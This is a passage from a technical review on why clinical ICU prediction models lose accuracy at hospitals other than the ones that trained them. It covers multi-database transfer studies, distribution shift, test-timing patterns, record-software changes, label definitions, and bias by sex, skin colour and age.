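Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability of Machine Learning Prediction*, tested recurrent and convolutional networks directly. They started from 334,812 ICU stays in the Amsterdam, Bern, eICU and MIMIC-IV databases, and converted the variables to common definitions and units. They then trained a GRU, a TCN and a transformer for three tasks:

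- death in the ICU, predicted once after 24 hours, for patients who stayed at least 30 hours
- onset of acute kidney injury within the next six hours, predicted every hour
- onset of sepsis within the next six hours, predicted every hour

The networks received 48 hourly variables, mostly vital signs and laboratory values, together with age, sex, height and weight. The inputs included no data on drugs or procedures, so the networks could not directly use the local treatment policy. But they included markers for missing values, which could show when staff had ordered tests.

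At the hospitals that supplied the training data, the AUROC ranged from 0.838 to 0.869 for death, 0.823 to 0.866 for kidney injury, and 0.749 to 0.824 for sepsis. At other hospitals it fell by as much as 0.200.

The preprint, whose figures differ slightly from the published ones, gives a score for every pair of databases. These are the GRU's average losses compared with a local GRU.

| Source and target | Death | Kidney injury | Sepsis |
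|---|---|---|---|
| Between eICU and Boston | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| From either US database to Europe | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Between Amsterdam and Bern | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| From either European database to the US | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The models trained on US data transferred to other hospitals much better than those trained in Europe. One possible reason is that the US datasets were larger, with 182,774 stays from eICU and 75,652 from Boston, compared with 32,338 from Bern and 20,636 from Amsterdam. Rockenschaub and colleagues also suggest that European ICUs may treat sicker patients, so their data would include few of the milder cases that are common in the US. The study cannot separate these two explanations. Distance alone is a poor explanation, because the models also transferred badly between Amsterdam and Bern.

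The loss of accuracy also varies widely between tasks and target hospitals, which an average doesn't show. The GRU trained in Boston predicted kidney injury in Amsterdam almost as well as the local GRU did (0.884 against 0.885), but in Bern it scored 0.709, against 0.826 for the local one.

Averaged over all 12 pairs, the GRU's score fell by 0.07 for death, 0.12 for kidney injury and 0.09 for sepsis. The TCN's fell by 0.07, 0.13 and 0.10, so the drop was almost the same for the convolutional network as for the recurrent one. The transformer's score fell less for kidney injury (0.10), but mainly because its local scores were much lower.

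The study builds on work by Moor and colleagues, who prepared the same kind of data to predict sepsis across several countries. According to Rockenschaub and colleagues, Moor's group also saw lower accuracy at new sites, particularly when they moved models from European patients to US ones. But the two studies counted sepsis differently, so they were predicting rather different events even on the same patients. Moor and colleagues found sepsis in up to 37% of the Bern stays and Rockenschaub and colleagues in 6.6%, probably because the later study required at least three days of antibiotics.

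### Training on several databases at once

Rockenschaub and colleagues also trained models on three databases together and tested them on the fourth. Based on the preprint's scores, the GRU had these average losses compared with a local model.

| Training data | Death | Kidney injury | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One other database, on average | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| The best single database for each target | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
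| All three other databases | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Pooling roughly halved the loss for death, cut it by about two-fifths for kidney injury and removed most of it for sepsis. For kidney injury, the pooled model did worse than the best single-source model at all four targets. But a hospital that has not tested the models itself cannot know which single source would suit it best, and with pooling it does not have to guess. Moor and colleagues reduced the loss in a similar way, by combining the predictions of several sepsis models.

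The pooled models ranked patients fairly well but often predicted risks that were too high. Correcting the risks on validation data did not prevent this, because those data came from the training hospitals. An alarm threshold chosen on the pooled data could therefore produce many more alerts than expected at the new hospital.

Models trained on the pool plus the target's own records mostly did about as well as local ones. The exception was sepsis in Amsterdam, where the GRU rose from 0.753 to 0.808. Amsterdam had only 764 stays with sepsis, probably too few to train a good network. A local model is thus a fair benchmark only if it has enough patients to learn from. Otherwise, a small gap between it and the outside model may just mean that both are poor.

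### Five methods meant to help models generalise

Ordinary pooled training minimises the average error, so a network can do well by learning patterns that hold at only some hospitals. Rockenschaub and colleagues tried five methods that should favour patterns common to all the hospitals. The results below are for kidney injury, with each database in turn left out of training and used for testing.

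| Method | What it adds to training | Amsterdam | Bern | eICU | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pooling | nothing | 0.856 | 0.683 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| CORAL | a penalty if the network's internal values are distributed differently in different databases | 0.851 | 0.713 | 0.723 | 0.822 |
| VREx | a penalty if the error is larger in some databases than in others | 0.802 | 0.754 | 0.656 | 0.746 |
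| Fishr | a penalty if the gradients vary by different amounts in different databases | 0.699 | 0.730 | 0.636 | 0.696 |
| MLDG | a requirement that each update also reduce the error on a training database held back from it | 0.840 | 0.682 | 0.743 | 0.825 |
| GroupDRO | extra weight for the database with the largest error | 0.856 | 0.686 | 0.815 | 0.833 |

VREx produced the largest gain in the study, from 0.683 to 0.754 in Bern, but it made predictions clearly worse at the other three targets. Someone preparing a model for a new hospital would not know in advance which result to expect.

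GroupDRO was the safest choice. Across the three tasks and four targets, it was significantly better than ordinary pooling in two of the 12 cases and never significantly worse. Even this is weak evidence, because the researchers made 60 comparisons and counted a difference as significant if its p-value was below 0.1, so about six significant differences would be expected by chance alone.

Each training set also contained only three databases, which gave the methods very few examples of how hospitals can differ. Rockenschaub and colleagues point out that more databases might help these methods, but would probably help ordinary pooling as well.

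### Why models seem to travel well within eICU

Other researchers have found much smaller losses. Zhang and colleagues used only eICU data, training models in some US regions and testing them in others, and their ordinary models already worked well everywhere. Spathis and Hyland also had trouble finding groups of eICU patients on whom the models failed.

Rockenschaub and colleagues see this as an extreme case of pooling. With 208 hospitals in the database, the training set almost always includes at least one that resembles the test hospital. The hospitals also all used the same telehealth programme, which may have made their records more alike than records from four unrelated databases. A model's success within eICU is therefore only modest evidence that it would work in Bern.

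A model that loses little accuracy on average can still perform much worse at some hospitals. Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, used 50,106 stays from 46 eICU hospitals. They trained a logistic regression on half of the hospitals to predict death in hospital from the first 24 hours of data, and tested it on each of the others separately. In cross-validation on the training hospitals, where models are tested on patients left out of their training data, the AUROC was 0.854. The AUROCs at the new hospitals lay around this value but ranged from 0.688 to 0.933.

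Some of that spread is due to chance. At a hospital with 500 patients, of whom perhaps 40 die, chance alone can easily move the AUROC by 0.08 in either direction. That could explain the 0.933, but probably not the 0.688.

The ratio of actual to predicted deaths ranged from 0.56, where the model predicted almost 1.8 times as many deaths as occurred, to 1.43, where it predicted about 30% fewer than occurred. Rescaling each hospital's measurements by its own averages made no noticeable difference.

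### When a local model is worse

Johnson and colleagues then asked how many patients a hospital needs before its own model outperforms an outside model. At the largest test hospital, they set aside 500 patients for scoring and trained local models on growing numbers of the rest. The local model's AUROC rose from 0.614 with the smallest sample to 0.796 with 2,400 patients, still well below the outside model's 0.849. They saw a similar pattern at other hospitals.

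Recalibrating the outside model on the local patients left its AUROC at 0.849 throughout, because recalibration did not change how the model ranked the patients.

A newer study seems to contradict this. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) compared MIMIC-IV, which comes from Boston, with the records of 25,062 patients at a university hospital in Dresden, Germany. They trained one set of models on Dresden patients alone and another on the same patients plus 55,832 samples from Boston. These are the numbers of Dresden patients at which the local model became better than the combined one at predicting death.

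| Model | Dresden patients needed |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 500 |
| Additive model (a separate curve for each input) | 1,250 |
| Boosted trees | 4,250 |

In Dresden, 500 patients were enough for a local logistic regression, but at the eICU hospital 2,400 were too few, probably because the outside data were more useful there. Johnson and colleagues took those data from 23 American hospitals in the same programme as the target hospital. For Dresden, Bohlen and colleagues used data from one hospital on another continent, whose patients far outnumbered the local ones in the combined training set. The eICU model also had 82 inputs, compared with 28 in Dresden, and a model with more inputs usually needs more patients.

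Models trained on data from many hospitals can also lose accuracy at a new one if the outcome depends on local decisions. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* describes models that predict whether a child in hospital will need intensive care. They performed very well in a database from many institutions but much worse at one new hospital, where models built locally by the same method performed very well. The paper suggests that where a child receives care depends on free beds, available nurses and local protocols.

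### Losses that depend on the direction

Bohlen and colleagues trained six kinds of model, none of them recurrent or convolutional, at hospitals in Boston and Dresden, and tested each model at the other hospital. For predicting death in the ICU, the AUROC fell by 0.06 to 0.12 in either direction. For predicting stays of seven days or longer, it fell by 0.15 to 0.20 when models from Boston were tested in Dresden, but by only 0.01 to 0.09 when models from Dresden were tested in Boston. They infer that the two hospitals differ fundamentally in what determines the length of a stay.

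These losses are all measured against each model's score at its own hospital, but long stays were harder to predict in Dresden. The best local model had an AUROC of 0.737 there and 0.784 in Boston. If this difference of about 0.05 applies to every kind of model, transferred models score roughly 0.10 to 0.15 below a local model in Dresden and 0.05 to 0.14 below one in Boston. That removes much of the difference between the two directions, although models from Boston still lose somewhat more.

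*Data-driven prediction of continuous renal replacement therapy survival* studied patients on continuous dialysis at two medical centres. A model trained at UCLA scored 0.835 there and 0.633 at Cedars-Sinai, a fall of 0.20. A model trained at Cedars-Sinai also scored higher at UCLA than at Cedars-Sinai. The prediction task may therefore be harder at Cedars-Sinai, in which case the fall overstates how much accuracy the UCLA model lost by moving.

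Bohlen and colleagues' main conclusion is that simple models perform better than complex ones at another hospital. Logistic regression usually lost the least accuracy, and a plain neural network or boosted trees usually lost the most. This is partly because the complex models started with higher accuracy, but either logistic regression or an additive model still had the highest score at the other hospital in every task, whichever hospital the models were trained on. The result is a reason for caution about neural networks in general, but it comes from only two hospitals. The 25 evaluations behind each comparison reuse the same two sets of patients, so the significance tests cannot show that the ranking would hold for another pair of hospitals.

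The table below lists some of the transfers from these studies. In the Dresden row, the local score comes from the best local model, which was a different type from the one transferred.

| Study | Task | Source | Target | AUROC away | AUROC of local model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockenschaub and colleagues | Death in the ICU | eICU | Boston | 0.848 | 0.869 |
| Rockenschaub and colleagues | Death in the ICU | Bern | eICU | 0.730 | 0.856 |
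| Rockenschaub and colleagues | Kidney injury | Boston | Amsterdam | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| Rockenschaub and colleagues | Kidney injury | Amsterdam | eICU | 0.675 | 0.875 |
| Rockenschaub and colleagues | Sepsis | eICU | Boston | 0.769 | 0.824 |
| Rockenschaub and colleagues | Sepsis | Amsterdam | eICU | 0.598 | 0.741 |
| Johnson and colleagues | Death in hospital | 23 eICU hospitals | another eICU hospital | 0.849 | 0.796 |
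| Bohlen and colleagues | Stay of seven days or longer | Boston | Dresden | 0.583 | 0.737 |
| Dam and colleagues | Return to the ICU or death | OLVG | Maasstad | 0.705 | 0.709 |
| Dam and colleagues | Return to the ICU or death | Maasstad | Amsterdam UMC | 0.697 | 0.765 |

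## Why accuracy is lost

The GRU that Rockenschaub and colleagues trained in Boston predicted kidney injury well in Amsterdam but much less well in Bern. Some difference between Boston and Bern must have lowered its accuracy, but any two hospitals differ in hundreds of ways at once, including their patients, monitors, software, testing habits and treatment rules. Measuring the effect of one difference requires changing it while everything else stays the same, and few studies do that.

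### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let x stand for a patient's inputs and let y be 1 if the event follows and 0 if it does not. P(x, y) is how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs at a hospital. It can be split in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

P(x) is how common each set of inputs is, and P(y) is how common the event is. P(y | x) is the risk of the event for a patient with inputs x, which a model is trained to estimate. P(x | y) is how common each set of inputs is among patients who have the event, or among those who don't.

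| What changes | What stays the same | Visible without outcome data? | Does recalibration repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs, P(x) | P(y given x) | yes | only partly |
| The frequency of the event, P(y) | P(x given y) | sometimes | yes |
| The link, P(y given x) | possibly P(x) | no | only if the ranking still holds |

The inputs change when a model moves from Amsterdam, where most patients are surgical, to the eICU hospitals, where most are medical. Even if patients with the same readings have the same risk in both places, the model can lose accuracy, because real models are only approximations and tend to be worst for the kinds of patients that were rare in training. Comparing the two sets of inputs reveals this shift. Recalibration corrects the average predicted risk, but it doesn't fill the gaps in what the model learned about medical patients.

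Inputs also change when hospitals measure differently. *STREAM* describes a model that sorts ICU patients into physiological states. Its developers trained it on eICU and had to align the values before using it on 84,517 stays from MIMIC-IV, a Boston dataset. This kind of alignment replaces a Boston reading at the 90th percentile with the 90th percentile value in eICU. That is reasonable if the monitors differ, but if Boston patients really have higher lactate, it hides the fact that they are sicker. A monitor that reads 3 mmHg too low also changes the link between the reading and the patient's condition, because a recorded pressure of 63 now belongs to a patient whose true pressure is 66.

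*Early prediction of hemodynamic interventions in the intensive care unit* provides an unusually clean example of a change in how often patients receive the predicted treatment. The model predicts treatments that support the circulation, and its developers tested it on 15,981 stays from MIMIC-III. They then discarded enough treated patients to lower their share from 37.8% to 11%, the rate in the training data.

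| Share of patients treated | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.8% | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| 11% | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.95 |

The patients who remained looked the same as before, so the ranking was just as good. The positive predictive value fell even though the second row uses a stricter threshold, and it would have been about 0.43 with the first row's threshold.

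This kind of shift multiplies every patient's odds by the same number, the new odds of the event divided by the old odds. Here that is (0.11 / 0.89) / (0.378 / 0.622), or about 0.20. A patient with a 50% risk in the full group has about a 17% risk in the smaller one. On the log odds scale, only the intercept changes, so recalibration corrects the shift exactly.

A hospital can sometimes estimate a change in the frequency of cases before it knows any outcomes. Suppose a model flags 80% of cases and 15% of other patients. If the share of cases is p, it will flag 0.80p + 0.15(1 − p) of all patients. A new hospital where it flags 21.5% should have p = 10%. But this works only if cases and non-cases look the same at both hospitals, because a new type of monitor could also raise the share of flagged patients.

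The link changes when the same inputs lead to different outcomes, as with the two invented hospitals that ventilate 60 and 20 of every 100 identical patients. Comparing the inputs can't reveal this change because they are the same, so someone has to record what happened to the patients. If both hospitals ventilate their sickest patients first, recalibration is enough. But if the second hospital uses masks for pneumonia and tubes for everything else, the ranking of patients by their chance of being ventilated also changes, and the model has to learn the new ranking from new data.

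### When the timing of a test is a warning sign

Testing habits can change the link between a patient's record and outcome even when the patients are the same. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) showed that the timing of a test can reveal a lot about a patient's chances of survival. The study covered all 669,452 patients treated within one year at two Boston hospitals, neither of them the source of MIMIC, and checked who was still alive three years later. For 272 kinds of laboratory test, it compared how well survival was predicted by the result and by the hour, the weekday and the time since the previous test.

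The white cell count is their main example. A count outside the normal range can indicate an infection or leukaemia, among other things.

| White cell count | When the test took place | Alive three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 am | 85.4% |
| Too low | 4 pm | 93.0% |
| Too high | 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Normal | less than a day after the previous test | 78.9% |
| Too low | at least a year after the previous test | 97.4% |
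| Too high | at least a year after the previous test | 95.3% |

Patients with a normal result at 4 am did worse than patients with an abnormal result at 4 pm. This is because doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so a test at that hour is a sign that they were concerned about the patient.

For 233 of the 272 tests, whether the test had been ordered at all was associated with survival, after adjusting for age, sex and race. Ordering a test was usually associated with worse survival, but for 22 tests, such as cholesterol, it was associated with better survival, because doctors order these at routine check-ups. For 174 tests, the result, the timing or both improved the prediction, and for 118 of these the timing predicted survival better than the result did. Among the tests in Mrs Keller's table, timing was the better predictor for creatinine, white cells, platelets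 and bilirubin, and the result was better for lactate.

Timing probably matters less in intensive care than these figures suggest. Agniel and colleagues included outpatients, so the figures partly compare people in a hospital bed at 4 am with people visiting a clinic in the afternoon. They found that the setting explained some, but not all, of the effect of the hour. In an ICU everyone is an inpatient, and many units draw blood at fixed times. Agniel and colleagues also measured nothing at a third hospital, and say only that a model of this kind might not be useful outside the two they studied.

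Testing habits also affect which patients enter a study. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared patients by the risk class assigned by anaesthetists. Patients in class 4, who have severe, life-threatening disease, had about five times as many days with laboratory results as the healthy patients in class 1. A rule that excludes patients with sparse records therefore tends to keep sicker people. The same rule would keep nearly everyone at a hospital that tests all its patients often.

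Such habits can mislead a model. Suppose nurses at hospital A repeat a lactate test only when a patient worries them. They repeat it for 20% of patients, and 20% of those patients go into circulatory failure, compared with 4% of the rest. Hospital B has the same kind of patients but repeats the test for everyone every four hours.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a repeat test | 20% | 100% |
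| Patients who go into failure | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Average risk predicted from the repeat test | 7.2% | 20% |
| AUROC of the repeat test alone | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Every patient at hospital B gets the repeat test, so a model that learned at hospital A how the test relates to risk would predict 20% for all of them, almost three times too high. Recalibration could bring the average prediction back to 7.2%, but it could not restore the ranking of patients, because a test that everyone receives can't be used to tell them apart.

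### Observation patterns at home and away

*Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (Pike, October 2026) examines whether this happens with real patients. Pike trained models to predict death in hospital from data on the first 48 hours of intensive care. The training data came from 7,762 Boston patients in MIMIC-III, whose stays the hospital had recorded with its newer software, MetaVision. He then tested the models on 21,682 Boston patients from 2013 or later and on 43,878 eICU patients from 204 hospitals.

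Pike added inputs in stages. The smallest set relevant here has 41 inputs, mainly each patient's latest values. The next adds summaries of how those values had changed, such as their trend, variability and severity, for a total of 325. The third adds observation patterns, for a total of 500. He left out ventilation and level of consciousness because he could not define them the same way in both databases.

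The main measure is the log loss, which for each patient is −ln of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. If the model predicts a 30% risk of death, a patient who dies adds 1.20 and a patient who survives adds 0.36. A better model has a lower average over all patients, and poor ranking and poor calibration both raise that average.

| Tested on | Inputs | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
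| Later Boston patients | latest values | 0.2979 | 0.849 |
| Later Boston patients | plus trends | 0.2843 | 0.870 |
| Later Boston patients | plus observation patterns | 0.2787 | 0.876 |
| 204 eICU hospitals | latest values | 0.3087 | 0.790 |
| 204 eICU hospitals | plus trends | 0.2943 | 0.819 |
| 204 eICU hospitals | plus observation patterns | 0.2953 | 0.818 |

Trends in the values helped in every dataset. In eICU they reduced the log loss by 0.0145, with reductions in 91% of the 79 hospitals that had enough patients and deaths to judge separately. When Pike redrew the training patients at random and refitted the models 30 times, trends helped in eICU every time.

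Observation patterns reduced the log loss by 0.0056 in Boston but raised it by 0.0011 in eICU, where the uncertainty range (−0.0009 to +0.0036) includes both a small benefit and a small harm. They helped in only 11 of the 30 refits and in 48% of all the hospitals. When every hospital counted equally, the patterns made predictions slightly but clearly worse.

Pike then trained models on eICU instead. These models did benefit from observation patterns, both at eICU hospitals left out of training and in Boston.

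| Trained on | Tested on | Change in log loss from adding observation patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, 7,762 patients | later Boston patients | −0.0056 |
| Boston, 7,762 patients | eICU | +0.0011 |
| eICU | eICU hospitals left out of training | −0.0040 |
| eICU | Boston, the 7,762 patients | −0.0054 |
| eICU | later Boston patients | −0.0038 |
| eICU, cut to 7,762 patients | Boston, the 7,762 patients | −0.0084 |
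| eICU, cut to 7,762 patients | later Boston patients | −0.0020 |

The last two rows rule out the simplest explanation, that eICU has more patients. Adding the later Boston patients made the Boston training set almost four times as large, but observation patterns still brought no clear benefit in eICU. Pike concludes that variety in measurement habits may contribute more than the number of patients. Training on data from many hospitals lets a model learn which patterns mean the same thing at most of them, which it can't learn from one hospital's data.

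Most other studies cannot separate the effect of more varied training data from the effect of more patients. *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock*, also from 2026, attributes the network's loss of accuracy mainly to distribution shift and less to Amsterdam's small number of cases, about a tenth of those in MIMIC-III. Training on pooled data improved the results, but pooling adds both patients and variety, so either could explain the improvement.

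Pike's conclusion is plausible, but it rests on one hospital and one collection of hospitals, which also differ in their patients and in how they define variables. He decided to run the reverse experiments after seeing the main results. A better test would compare models trained on equal numbers of patients from one eICU hospital and from fifty.

### How fragile the patterns are

In other experiments, Pike kept only about a quarter of each eICU patient's readings and varied which ones he kept. He did not retrain the Boston models. Keeping readings spread over the 48 hours, instead of a random quarter, lowered the log loss by 0.007 for the model with trends and by 0.043 for the model with observation patterns. Deleting the last 12 hours of readings, instead of the same number at random, raised it by 0.007 with trends and by 0.032 with observation patterns.

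These effects are several times larger than the 0.004 to 0.006 gain from observation patterns under good conditions. A change in the measurement schedule or a broken data feed could therefore reduce accuracy by more than the patterns improved it. However, the deletions were artificial, since nurses do not skip readings at random. Keeping different readings also changes the values the model receives.

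For models trained within eICU, the benefit of using observation patterns shrank from 0.0040 with complete records to 0.0007 with half the readings. With a quarter of the readings, using the patterns worsened performance by 0.0050. Retraining on equally thinned records restored a benefit of about 0.004 in both cases, so the patterns still contained information, but the original model had been fitted to a different measurement schedule. The retrained models did worse on complete records. Recalibration restored the benefit when half the readings remained, but not clearly when a quarter did.

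Observation patterns seem to explain only a small part of this model's loss of accuracy at other hospitals. Between the later Boston patients and eICU, the AUROC fell by 0.058 for the model with observation patterns and by 0.051 for the model with trends only. Leaving the patterns out would thus have avoided about an eighth of the fall, and the score in eICU would have been almost the same. The comparison is rough, because part of the fall may reflect patients who are harder to rank. Trends also carry some information about measurement, since a slope needs at least two readings.

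### Whether a model should use them

The evidence favours leaving observation patterns out of a model that is trained at one hospital and meant for others. In Pike's study, including them did not improve average performance at the new hospitals and made the model much more sensitive to the measurement schedule. Pike cites two other studies from 2026 that support this. In one, such features made models that predict death from sepsis transfer less well, and in the other, they added little to trends when predicting kidney injury.

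*Measuring the Stability of EHR- and EKG-based Predictive Models* (2018) makes a related comparison outside intensive care. Its models predicted the result of a blood test for heart attacks from either past diagnoses and drugs or a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. The models that used tracings were more stable between patients who used the health system often and those who rarely did. This is consistent with the idea that measurements of the body transfer better than data that reflect how people receive care.

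In models trained at many hospitals, measurement patterns brought a modest benefit that carried over to new hospitals. Using them in such models seems reasonable, provided that somebody checks the model whenever the measurement schedule changes. In a model trained and used only at one hospital in Boston, the patterns raised the AUROC from 0.870 to 0.876. Whether a gain of that size justifies a more fragile model depends on how stable the hospital's measurement habits are.

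Agniel and colleagues would object to discarding the patterns altogether. They argue that the timing of a test captures a doctor's experience and intuition, which the record rarely contains in any other form. This is a good argument for using timing to forecast how many beds a unit will need. It is a weaker argument for using timing in an alert, because the alert goes to the same staff whose suspicion produced the pattern. The commercial sepsis model in Michigan had little predictive value once Kamran and colleagues removed the predictions made after doctors had begun to act.

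Removing the testing patterns from a model's input is also difficult. GRU-D receives them explicitly, as markers, but filled-in values alone can still reveal when tests were done. If lactate stays at exactly 1.7 for four hours and then changes, for example, the change shows when someone repeated the test. Deleting the markers therefore does not guarantee that a recurrent or convolutional network's predictions are independent of the schedule. Thinning out the test records, as Pike did, is a more direct way to check whether they depend on it.

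### New software at the same hospital

The clearest measurement of a single cause of lost accuracy comes from a change of record software. In 2008, the Boston hospital that supplies the MIMIC data replaced CareVue with MetaVision. The doctors and patients presumably changed little that year, but every measurement got a new label in the database. Heart rate, for example, went from item 211 to item 220045.

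In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), Nestor, McDermott and colleagues used the year of each stay, which the public version of MIMIC-III hides, after obtaining permission. They predicted death in the ICU from the first 24 hours of 21,877 stays. They tested the models on each year from 2003 to 2012, training on all earlier years each time. One version of the models used 181 database items unchanged. The other used 68 clinical concepts that experts had made by merging those items. For example, the two heart rate items became one variable.

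| Model | Average AUROC, raw items | Average AUROC, merged | Largest fall, raw items | Largest fall, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

With raw items, the models became much less accurate after the change because columns they had relied on went blank and the new columns had no past data to learn from. Merging the items removed about four-fifths of the random forest's largest fall in accuracy and nearly all of the logistic regression's, but a smaller share of the two recurrent networks' falls. These figures compare the first test year with the worst later one, so they partly reflect chance.

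GRU-D began to recover after about two years of new data, while most of the other models using raw items did not recover quickly. Automatically merging items by their written descriptions helped GRU-D and logistic regression somewhat, but did not restore the performance of the LSTM and the random forest.

Nearly all studies of MIMIC shuffle the years, which hides the loss of accuracy on future years. With raw items, the random forest had an AUROC of 0.82 on shuffled data but averaged 0.76 on future years. With merged items, the scores were 0.86 and 0.85.

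This experiment shows that software alone can greatly reduce accuracy, but it explains little of the loss between databases in the studies above. Rockenschaub and colleagues, for instance, had already converted their four databases to common definitions. The risk is greater in daily use, where an overnight update could rename a column that a running alert depends on.

Pike also took models trained on CareVue patients and tested them on MetaVision patients at the same hospital, with the variables matched. Observation patterns still helped, even though the hospital had completely changed its software. Their failure in eICU is therefore more likely due to different staff habits than to differences in how computers stored the readings.

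### Treatment policy and the definition of the event

*External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* describes rules that can break the link between a patient's condition and the outcome. The models predict whether a child will be in intensive care 6 to 30 hours later. The ICU at the new hospital, in Washington, takes every child under three who needs continuous drugs to open the airways and every patient who needs hourly neurological checks. Other hospitals may care for the same patients on an ordinary ward.

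The outside models had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.55 there, compared with 0.91 to 0.94 for local models of the same design. At a threshold of 50%, they identified fewer than 1% of the periods in intensive care. An analysis of the inputs is consistent with the policy explanation. The coma score and certain drugs common among ventilated children in Washington were more important in the local models than in the outside ones.

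Policy probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though. Very sick children surely go to intensive care under any hospital's rules, yet the outside models ranked children no better than chance. A mismatch in how the two datasets coded drugs or filled in missing values could also have caused a drop this large. The rules show that treatment policy can be a cause, but the study has no comparison that would measure how much of the gap it explains.

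A difference in hospital policy can also look like a difference in the patients. Londschien and colleagues list possible sources of shift among their nine databases, including hospitals' willingness to prescribe certain drugs, the frequency of laboratory tests, hardware, software and the selection of patients. Starting a vasopressor is part of the definition of circulatory failure, so a higher rate at one hospital could come from any of these.

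Accuracy can also suffer when hospitals record the event differently. The databases from Zhejiang and Zigong contain very few readings of mean arterial pressure, one of the two things needed to recognise circulatory failure, so a patient whose pressure falls unrecorded may count as stable. In the Boston test of the model for circulatory treatments, the label covered drugs that raise blood pressure or strengthen the heartbeat but left out fluids and transfusions, so the model had to predict a somewhat different event from the one it had learned.

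Whether a health system has more or fewer cases than the one that supplied the training data can depend on how the condition is defined. *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model* compares six US health systems. All five systems that received the model had fewer patients with acute kidney injury of any severity than the system that supplied the training data, but three of them had more patients with moderate or severe injury.

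Errors in the label lower the measured accuracy of any model, however good. Suppose a model has a true AUROC of 0.85, and at the new hospital 20% of the recorded events are mistakes that strike patients at random. The model can rank a mistaken event above a non-event only half the time, so the measured AUROC is about

0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.78.

The fall of 0.07 is as large as many of the losses between hospitals, yet the predictions are no worse. Comparing the outside model with a local one partly protects against this, because random mistakes in the labels lower both scores. It does not help when the labels differ systematically. If one hospital counts transfusions and another does not, the local model learns the local definition and the outside model seems to fail.

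### Women and men

Patients also differ between hospitals, and a model may be less accurate for groups that were rare in its training data. In 2019, Google's subsidiary DeepMind used records from the US health service for veterans, most of whom are men, to build a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. The records covered more than 700,000 patients, according to the University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works*.

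Jie Cao and colleagues at Michigan examined the model in 2022 and found an AUROC of about 0.84 in men and 0.71 in women for the most severe stage of kidney injury, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Troubling' study finds Google's kidney disease-predicting AI performs worse in women*. They tested the obvious explanation, that the model had seen too few women, by adding women's records to the training data. In a general population, this largely closed the gap.

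The gap remained among veterans, and the corrected model performed even worse, so a shortage of women in the training data cannot fully explain the gap. Women veterans may differ from other women in their illnesses or in how the hospitals test and treat them. There may also have been too few women to score the model reliably. Adding data on an underrepresented group from elsewhere does not ensure that a model will work for that group at a particular hospital.

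A model can be about as accurate for women as for men. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* (2026) reports AUROCs of about 0.82 to 0.84 for both sexes, and no significant drop in any major racial group. AUROCs were lower, about 0.79, for patients with sepsis or cirrhosis. Even when AUROCs are equal, a single threshold may produce a larger share of false alerts in some groups than in others.

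### Ethnicity and the fingertip sensor

Some differences come from the measuring device. A pulse oximeter shines light through the finger and estimates oxygen saturation from the amount that passes through. Dark skin absorbs some of the light, which tends to make the device read too high. In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues reported that, among patients with reassuring readings, Black patients were about three times as likely as white patients to have dangerously low oxygen in their arterial blood.

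If an oxygen reading of 93% usually means a true level of 92% in white patients and 89% in Black patients, the link between the reading and the risk differs between the groups. A model trained mostly on white patients would then underestimate the danger for Black patients. The system for respiratory failure that Hüser and colleagues built in Bern relies heavily on continuous oxygen readings, so this kind of error could delay its alarms.

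Comparing the inputs would not expose the problem, because the recorded values look normal. Perets, Stagno and colleagues (2024), in *Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records*, group such errors with clinicians' unconscious biases and the way people collect and label data. The sensor's error is well established, but none of the transfer studies above measured how much of a model's loss of accuracy at another hospital comes from it.

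### Children and hospitals with fewer resources

Normal vital signs depend strongly on age. The shock index, which is the heart rate divided by the systolic blood pressure (the peak pressure of each heartbeat), is used to detect shock, a dangerous failure of the circulation. A value above 0.7 is a common warning sign in adults, but the limit for babies up to three months old is 2.3. A baby that young with a heart rate of 140 and a systolic pressure of 80 has an index of 1.75, which is below the limit for its age but far above the adult limit. A model trained on adults could therefore raise an alarm for a healthy infant.

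These limits come from *Generalizing intensive care AI across time scales in resource-limited settings* (Devadiga, Singh and colleagues, April 2026). The paper introduces SafeICU, a database from an eight-bed children's ICU in New Delhi where bedside monitors stored a reading every 15 seconds. In many poorer hospitals, nurses write down vital signs only occasionally, so Devadiga and colleagues asked whether a model trained on frequent readings still works with sparse ones.

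The researchers converted four vital signs from 984 stays of 621 children into short codes. A transformer learned to guess codes that had been hidden from it, in steps of five minutes. Boosted trees then used the transformer's internal values to predict shock within eight hours.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Shock in children, readings every 5 minutes | AUROC 0.87 |
| Shock in children, readings every 10 to 60 minutes, no retraining | AUROC 0.78 to 0.88 |
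| Guessing hidden codes in adults, transformer trained on children | 87% correct |
| Guessing hidden codes in adults, transformer trained on adults | 87% correct |
| Guessing hidden codes in children, transformer trained on adults | 74% correct |

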